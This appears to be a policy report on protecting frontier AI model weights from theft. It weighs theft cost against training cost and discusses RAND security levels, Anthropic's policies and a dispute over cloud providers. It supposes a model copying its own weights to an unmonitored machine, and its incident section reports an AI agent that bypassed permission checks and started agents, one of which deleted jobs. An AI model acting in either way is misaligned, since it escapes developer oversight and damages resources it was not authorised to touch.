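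A cap on outgoing data is one of the best protections against theft, but it does little against a saboteur, who only needs to get something in. Corrupting a model could therefore cost far less than A. R is also the wrong comparison, because training a separate model would not damage the rival's.

Banerjee mentions two other thieves for whom training a model is no substitute for stealing one. One is a hacker who believes AI should be free and wants to publish a company's model, which Banerjee considers very unlikely for a frontier model. The other is the model itself, which might copy its own weights to an unmonitored computer if its goals conflict with its developer's. It has no budget to compare with R. Thiergart and colleagues count such copying as a form of insider threat and expect defences against states to cover much of it, but their first draft includes no measures designed specifically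 for it.

### When failing the test matters little

A developer can also make the opposite mistake by spending heavily to protect weights that hardly anyone has a reason to steal. RAND limits its recommendations to models whose weights are critical to secure, and sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model that is already public. If a free open-weight model is just as capable, a thief gains very little by stealing a closed one, even if the theft costs a tiny fraction of R.

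In 2024, someone anonymously uploaded Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral that was more capable than the models Mistral published at the time. The company did not seem very upset. Its chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer and jokingly suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. Nevo, who tells the story in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, notes that Mistral had been fairly relaxed about who received the model. The leaker presumably spent almost nothing, so Mistral would have failed the test by a huge margin, yet the leak seems to have done little harm.

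A model that will soon be outdated may not justify much protection either. Suppose a model would cost $300 million to train and $20 million to steal, but the theft would take a year and an equally capable open-weight model will be released in five months. The developer fails the test because stealing the model costs a fifteenth as much as training it, but by the time the theft succeeded, the equivalent model would have been free for seven months.

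Nevo accepts that a model's age matters in competition between countries, although a stolen model might still put the country that stole it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But his main worry is that somebody will use a model "to do something terrible", and an outdated model may still make that possible.

An open-weight model with the same overall score may lack a dangerous ability that the closed model has. Its developer may have removed harmful material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can be ten times as effective as defences added afterwards at preventing people from retraining a model for harm. If only the closed model can help make a pathogen, the open model's availability does not justify weaker security for the closed one.

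Failing the test is most acceptable for a model that has a good free substitute and no unusually dangerous abilities. Even then, the company needs ordinary security for other reasons. Brundage, who opposes locking down every AI system, still expects companies to protect their users' data from non-state attackers.

### Whether to resist a top state

The hardest disagreement is about the few models whose theft could be disastrous. Brundage thinks companies should be able to protect these models extremely well, but he also thinks applying the same measures to every model would do more harm than good. He wants each company to choose between security and convenience according to how sensitive the model is. Some traditional measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. For example, if an American AI company required a government security clearance from everyone involved, it would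 lose many of the foreign researchers it depends on.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that by the time AI makes AI research ten times as fast, security should be good enough that a Chinese operation among the country's top few cyber priorities would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Soon afterwards, he wants equally strong protection against theft of algorithmic secrets and against misuse inside the company, such as a foreign state secretly using the company's computers for weapons research. He doesn't think companies are on track to achieve this. He concedes that such strong security may matter less if AI speeds up only researchers' labour and progress depends mostly on something else.

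The reason to protect such a model is that a thief could use it to make better ones. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research and might overtake the developer. R measures only what the country would have to spend to train that one model. The extra value of having the model sooner is hard to estimate when each improvement makes the next one easier.

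Greenblatt's standard is much stricter than the cost benchmark. In the previous section's example, the developer passed with A at $800 million and R at $500 million, yet ten attempts at $80 million each gave the state a 65 per cent chance of getting the weights. If the state made those ten attempts within two years, the developer would have to reduce each attempt's success rate to between 1 and 2.2 per cent to keep the state's overall chance between 10 and 20 per cent. A would then be between $3.6 billion and $7.6 billion, or 7 to 15 times R.

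Some people with experience of high-security work don't believe anyone can keep a file that is in constant use safe from a top state for two years. They also expect companies to reject the necessary measures, such as cutting systems off from outside networks and controlling every supplier, and to adopt weaker ones while pretending they are equivalent. A company that did adopt the full measures might slow down so much that a less careful competitor would take its place. On this view, companies would do better to prepare for the consequences of a theft, though they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

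The experts RAND consulted were just as divided. According to Nevo, some said standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, and others said nothing physically possible would. He thinks past attacks clearly refute the first view. He also considers the second somewhat overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to reach SL5, the strictest level of protection, by 2028 or 2029, without requiring them to use it now. Their task force, which includes engineers from frontier AI companies, wants developers to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. Buildings and chips have to come first because they take years to design. But the draft lists several problems that could defeat the plan. The task force doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff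 well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection between data centres against the most capable states.

The schedule also looks optimistic. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. Counting from 2026, companies would reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the most valuable models will have at best SL4 protection for about three years. Commenting on a plan that called for SL4 or higher, Asher Brass wrote that we should expect the most capable states to succeed in stealing a model protected at SL4 if they made the theft a top priority.

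*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes living with that weakness by using strong information security to keep weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, and deterrence to restrain superpowers. Each superpower would hold back from a dangerous bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project. This would make security easier, since a company would not have to defeat an OC5 operation alone. But a state that can sabotage a project may also be able to steal from it, and a rival would have to notice a secret theft before it could respond.

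The sceptics are probably right about the next few years. No company is known to have SL5 protection, and the people designing it say important parts may not work. The sceptics have less evidence that SL5 will remain impossible, since nobody has yet built a data centre designed mainly to keep one very large file from leaving. Brundage and Greenblatt also disagree less than it may seem. Brundage wants the strongest protection for a few models, and a model that speeds up research tenfold would surely be one of them.

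### A rule based on expected harm

An alternative to the cost benchmark is to spend more on security for as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Let T be the chance of a theft in a given year, M the chance that the thief then causes a disaster that would not have happened otherwise, and H the harm from that disaster. The expected harm each year is

T × M × H

The word "otherwise" in the definition of M takes account of the reply about marginal risk, because M is close to zero if the thief could easily have trained the model or downloaded an equivalent.

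The model that costs $8 million to train and $9 million to steal passes the test, but if T is 2 per cent, M is 1 per cent and H is $100 billion, the expected harm is $20 million a year. A security programme that costs $5 million a year and halves T would prevent $10 million of that harm each year, so it is worth paying for. The outdated model fails the test fifteenfold, but if a theft has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would do $10 million of damage in total, the expected harm is $1 million, and the same programme would waste money.

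The weakness of this rule is that nobody knows M or H to within a factor of ten. If M in the first example were 0.1 per cent, the programme would prevent only $1 million of harm a year and would no longer be worth its cost. RAND describes the assessment of large-scale risks from AI models as "a nascent field". A developer that wanted to save money could choose a convenient number, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. R is uncertain too, but it can be checked against the prices of chips and engineers.

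| Decision | More suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend protecting a lead over a rival that can train | Cost benchmark, with the value of time included | The rival can get the same ability for R |
| Whether to relax protection of an old model without dangerous abilities | Cost benchmark, together with the price of substitutes | The main loss is commercial |
| Whether to keep guarding an old model that can help make a pathogen | Expected harm | R falls each year but the danger does not |
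| How many employees may copy the weights | Expected harm | An insider may pay almost nothing, whatever R is |
| How much to spend preventing sabotage | Expected harm | Training another model does not achieve the saboteur's aim |
| Whether to build SL5 protection for a model that speeds up AI research | Expected harm | The thief could use the model to build better ones |

The two rules also differ on models that a company no longer offers to customers. Under the cost benchmark, an old model gradually stops needing attention because R keeps falling. Under the expected-harm rule, a developer whose old model could still help someone make a pathogen would have a reason to delete spare copies and store the remaining ones offline, which might cost very little.

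## Turning the test into a requirement and checking it

A company that wants to meet the cost benchmark has to turn "A must exceed R" into instructions for its engineers and a claim that outsiders can check. Anthropic took a step toward this in September 2023, the month after Amodei described the goal to Patel, by including the expense of theft in its safety policy. Later versions of the policy define the required security by type of attacker instead.

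### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were and set protections for each level. These levels do not match RAND's SL1 to SL5. For ASL-3 models, which would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, Anthropic (2023) promised security that non-state attackers were unlikely to beat and that states could not beat "without significant expense". It also sketched an ASL-4, at which theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors" even if many employees and the model itself helped them.

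Neither phrase refers to R. A $10 million operation would be a significant expense for most organisations, but that is only 1 per cent of the cost of the final training run of a late-2026 frontier model. "Prohibitively costly" could be a stricter standard than the benchmark, because a price that no state would pay may be far above what a state would spend on training its own model.

The 2023 policy also barred Anthropic from lowering a model's level on the grounds that other companies' language models posed the same danger. Anthropic could lower the level if, for example, defences against biological attacks improved.

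In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a released model, Claude Opus 4, for the first time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the standard then in force, which required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state campaigns that hit many targets indiscriminately. It left out "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. A revision that month also excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Until then, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

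Anthropic left out targeted state attacks because it expected testing to confirm that Opus 4 would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. A government that already employs weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners. This reasoning would hold whether stealing Opus 4 cost a state $1 million or $1 billion, so the standard is very weak evidence about A for a state.

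Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reserved protection against "state-level adversaries" for ASL-4. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, wanted to drop that plan, as he explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

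Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July 2026 update, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to pay for "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

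The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises what the company wrote a month later. Sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days remained out of scope, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet meet that bar. It also expected its weights to become more tempting to steal as it checked customers more strictly and made distillation harder. These measures raise S, so theft becomes the cheapest route for more attackers.

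### What other companies and the law ask for

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND levels of roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Most of these levels fall far short of the cost benchmark. SL2 corresponds to a professional hacker with a budget of $10,000, while R for a current frontier model is at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

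Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model with "High" capability in biology, cyber operations or self-improvement needs security controls of a matching standard, such as layered defences, tightly restricted access and independent audits. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI said it would halt development until it had worked out what protection the model needed.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) set their own "Security Goal", which must name the attackers they intend to resist, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. The EU therefore accepts an argument about substitutes that Anthropic rejected in 2023.

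California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. It sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with weak security could comply by describing it accurately.

None of these documents gives a dollar figure for A, probably because nobody could enforce one. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that a regime needs both clear requirements and a way to verify compliance. An inspector can check whether two people have to approve every copy of the weights, but not whether a theft would cost $500 million. A published figure would also help attackers plan their budgets, and it would soon be out of date.

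Another advantage of naming attackers is that it covers people who steal without spending much, such as employees. But it is vague, since two companies can both promise to stop corporate spies even if one costs ten times as much to rob as the other.

### From a dollar target to a RAND level

A developer that has estimated R can use the budgets of RAND's attack classes to find the security level it needs. If R is $1 million or less, SL3 is enough, because it should stop OC3 operations, which can cost up to $1 million. If R is between $1 million and $10 million, the developer needs SL4. Above $10 million, it should aim for SL5, unless it can show that its defences also stop operations somewhat larger than OC4.

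The level alone does not settle the matter, because an attacker can try again after a failure. With C as the direct cost of an attempt and p as its chance of success, as before, the developer passes only if

p < C / R

The table gives the highest success rate each class of operation can have before the developer fails the test. It uses RAND's maximum budgets and counts only direct spending. The last three values of R are the low, middle and high cases for a late-2026 frontier model.

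| Operation | R = $100 million | R = $800 million | R = $6 billion | R = $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3, $1 million | 1% | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| OC4, $10 million | 10% | 1.3% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| OC5, $1 billion | Any | Any | 17% | 4% |

A state that can mount an OC5 operation can also mount many OC4 ones, so the developer has to satisfy every row that applies to the attacker. If R is $800 million, a single OC5 operation already costs more than training. But the developer still fails the test if one in fifty OC4 operations succeeds, because each success then costs the attacker only $500 million on average.

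Counting penalties and lost tools loosens the requirement. If they add $70 million to the cost of each OC4 attempt, as in the worked example above, the developer can tolerate a 10 per cent success rate instead of 1.3 per cent. A developer that claims a RAND level should therefore state the success rate it assumes and whether it counted penalties and lost tools.

The required security level falls as a model ages. If R is $8 million and falls fourfold a year, it reaches $1 million after 18 months, and SL3 is then enough to meet the benchmark. A developer should relax its defences on that basis only if the model has no unusually dangerous abilities.

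### RAND's design for an SL5 data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a design that would meet SL5 for facilities that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that a component follows its specification) for the most important parts. Engineers would design the system from the overall concept down to the circuits and leave out every feature it does not need, because each extra feature gives an attacker another place to look for a flaw.

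RAND thinks developers could build such a centre today with proven technology. Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 is at least five years away, but their estimate is for companies that train frontier models. These companies change their software constantly and give many researchers access to their computers, whereas RAND's centre has fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints make the centre unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also urges interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping, so a working centre is still some way off.

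A single SL5 building would do little for A if copies of the same weights existed elsewhere. A thief could take the model from the cluster that trained it, from a backup or from an ordinary data centre that serves customers. The design would help most with a model that the developer never offers to the public, provided the training site was also well protected.

### What strict security costs in delay

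Karnofsky opposes a long pause for security because he expects other companies to continue if Anthropic stops. He also doubts that a pause would persuade governments to act. He thinks companies will for a long time be unable to show that the risks are low or to convince the public that they are high, and a company that paused then might seem to be crying wolf. He works for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in not pausing, but his argument does not depend on that interest.

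A developer in a race can estimate how much delay better security could be worth. Suppose it is six months ahead of its rivals and a theft would eliminate that lead. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent, it saves an expected 2.4 months of lead (0.4 × 6), so the developer should accept a delay of up to 2.4 months for it. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which might justify a much longer delay.

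By this reasoning, Karnofsky is right to reject a pause of several years as a way to keep a lead, but many useful measures take far less time. For instance, he considers limits on outgoing data a pretty good bet. He worries more that Anthropic's focus on protecting weights may have drawn effort away from the many small, "unsexy" security improvements that help against all kinds of attack.

A legal requirement would reduce the competitive disadvantage, because domestic rivals would have to slow down too, but an American law would not slow down a Chinese developer. Mitch and colleagues compare government-enforced standards with three looser arrangements. They expect enforced standards to give the best security and to be the most likely to defend against states, but also to burden companies the most. They expect self-regulation to burden companies the least and give the least security.

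### Evidence for a claimed A

The most direct evidence about A comes from penetration tests, in which a company pays skilled people to break in. If testers reach the weights for $2 million, a capable attacker could probably do it for a similar amount, and the developer should fix the weakness before claiming a higher value of A.

A failed test establishes much less. If n independent tests all fail, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. When each test costs B, A is therefore at least

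B / (3/n) = nB / 3

or about a third of everything the developer has spent on failed tests. Thirty failed tests at $2 million each cost $60 million and support a claim that A is at least about $20 million. To show in this way that A exceeds $800 million, a developer would have to spend about $2.4 billion on tests, three times what training the model again would cost.

Even that bound holds only for attackers who resemble the testers. Professional testers do not bribe or threaten employees, and they lack an intelligence agency's existing access and knowledge of undisclosed vulnerabilities. Repeated tests by the same team are also not independent, because a team that misses a route once may miss it every time.

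The developer can learn more from tests that start partway through the attack. It could give the testers an ordinary employee's account, then a privileged one, and record what each remaining step costs. It would still have to estimate what an attacker would pay to get such an account, but not the cost of the whole route. Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 included tests with access to privileged internal accounts.

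Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, work much like Schechter's measure of the cost to break a system. A $100,000 reward that nobody claims suggests that the flaw is expensive to find, or that anyone who knows of one can sell it for more elsewhere. But most bounties pay for a single flaw, while stealing weights usually requires several. The programme that Anthropic describes in most detail pays for ways to make a model give harmful answers, which a user can do without access to the weights.

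A developer could test the whole route a thief would take by offering a large reward for extracting a decoy file as big as the real weights and stored the same way. Anthropic's plans from 2024 mention fake weights as bait for intruders, so the idea is close to existing practice.

An auditor can confirm that a control exists and that staff use it, but usually cannot tell how much an attacker would have to spend to get around it. Anthropic holds several standard security certifications, and outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design. Under the current policy, Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes".

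Secrecy limits how well the public can judge A. The August 2026 report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people, but the public version omits the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Omitting the caveats is reasonable because publishing them could help a thief. An outside reviewer with the full text could judge A much better.

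Incident records, the last kind of evidence, are only as good as the monitoring behind them. The commentary on the August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents' work was monitored. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, and the theft of a copy of a model would leave no such sign.

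In another case, the setting that turned off safety filters for some of Anthropic's contractors also turned off logging of what the filters would have caught, and nobody noticed for about eleven months. A developer that cites a clean record should therefore show that its monitoring worked throughout the period and caught test intrusions.

### Confirmed thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the best-documented break-ins of 2026 at Anthropic did not reach the weights either. In April, contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including an unreleased version of Mythos, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had reached any weights.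 Anthropic also said that Cathedral, which entered the company's business systems in October, did not reach any weights.

These cases concern one company, so they cannot show that nobody stole frontier weights in 2026. The reporting rules also leave gaps. Under the EU's code, a company has five days to tell the European Commission's AI Office about a theft of weights, but neither the company nor the office has to tell the public. SB 53 requires a report of a theft only if it results in death or injury. A secret theft by a foreign intelligence service could easily stay out of the public record for years.

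### The dispute over cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own security standard. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, yet it ran Claude in many data centres owned by Amazon and Google and had just announced that it would use Microsoft's too. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the company's specialists would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that held the weights. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

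Habryka gave about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. He complained that Anthropic had listed corporate spies as attackers it could stop and had made no exception for the companies that held its weights.

Jason Clinton replied for Anthropic that ASL-3 protections applied in cloud environments as they did elsewhere. Karnofsky said the attack Habryka described was out of scope because the May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. As he read Karnofsky's definition, the exclusion covered 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 he had expected.

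Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and said he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. This helped Habryka's case, because under that reading an executive without such access would not count as a sophisticated insider, so the promise to stop corporate spies would still apply. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find the weights quite difficult to steal, but he was not personally confident of it.

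The technical question also stayed open. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that no employee can read customer data, and that an outside security company had found no gaps in this protection. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic itself had published a list of the measures data centres would need to resist them.

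Habryka had the better argument about what the policy promised. Anthropic requires its partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, but a provider's top executives may be able to override controls the provider runs.

A depends heavily on which attackers the developer excludes. Suppose a theft would cost criminals and ordinary corporate spies at least $700 million, a state $100 million, and a cloud technician with access to the right machines $7 million. If R is $500 million for whoever wants the model, a developer that counts only criminals and corporate spies passes the test. Although the weights are equally exposed in every case, the developer fails if it also counts states, and fails by a factor of about 70 if it counts the technician too.

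A theft approved by a cloud company's executives is different, because the company has so much to lose. The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued against Habryka that the damage to Microsoft from getting caught would far outweigh any gain. Suppose an attempt costs $1 million, succeeds half the time and has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost the company $50 billion. A is $2 million if it includes only direct spending, but about $10 billion if it also includes the expected loss from exposure. The larger figure is far above the $800 million that a leading AI company would pay to train an equivalent model. The developer would fail the test only if the executives thought their chance of exposure was below about 0.8 per cent.

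Habryka replied, in effect, that executives might believe something close to that. He imagined a company that attributes 30 per cent of its value to having the best model, and that could raise its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points through theft. The theft would be worth 3 per cent of the company's value. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the theft would be worthwhile unless exposure destroyed at least 30 per cent of that value. Hodak answered that executives would also face prison, and that no gain in the share price makes up for that.

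The technician is the more worrying case. An employee who sells the weights to a foreign government does not bear the damage to the cloud company, so most of the $10 billion no longer counts in the calculation.

### When to repeat the estimate

An estimate of A or R goes out of date quickly. If the cost of training the newest models grows 3.5-fold a year, R for whichever model is a company's best almost doubles in six months. If the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls fourfold a year, R for an existing model halves in the same time. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a developer could reasonably recalculate both costs on that schedule.

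Some events call for a new estimate immediately. A new flagship model raises R, so defences that passed the test a week earlier may now fail it. A new hosting site can lower A but cannot raise it, because a thief will choose the site that is cheapest to steal from. Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft therefore called for a new estimate, however good Microsoft's security was.

A break-in should also prompt a new estimate, even if the intruder never came near the weights. The contractors' key in April revealed a route through suppliers, and the company may have overestimated the cost of using it. Events that change R or S should also prompt a new estimate. Examples are a leak of training methods, the release of a strong open-weight model, and stricter controls on chips or distillation.

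A claim that outsiders could check would name the model, the date, the attackers and every site that holds the weights. For example, a developer might state that, as of 1 December 2026, stealing its newest model from any site would cost a state with an AI industry about $800 million, or $100 million excluding penalties and lost tools. It would then state that training an equivalent model would cost the same state $500 million. It would also say which insiders it had left out and how many serious tests had failed. The developer would probably share some of this only with a regulator or an outside reviewer.
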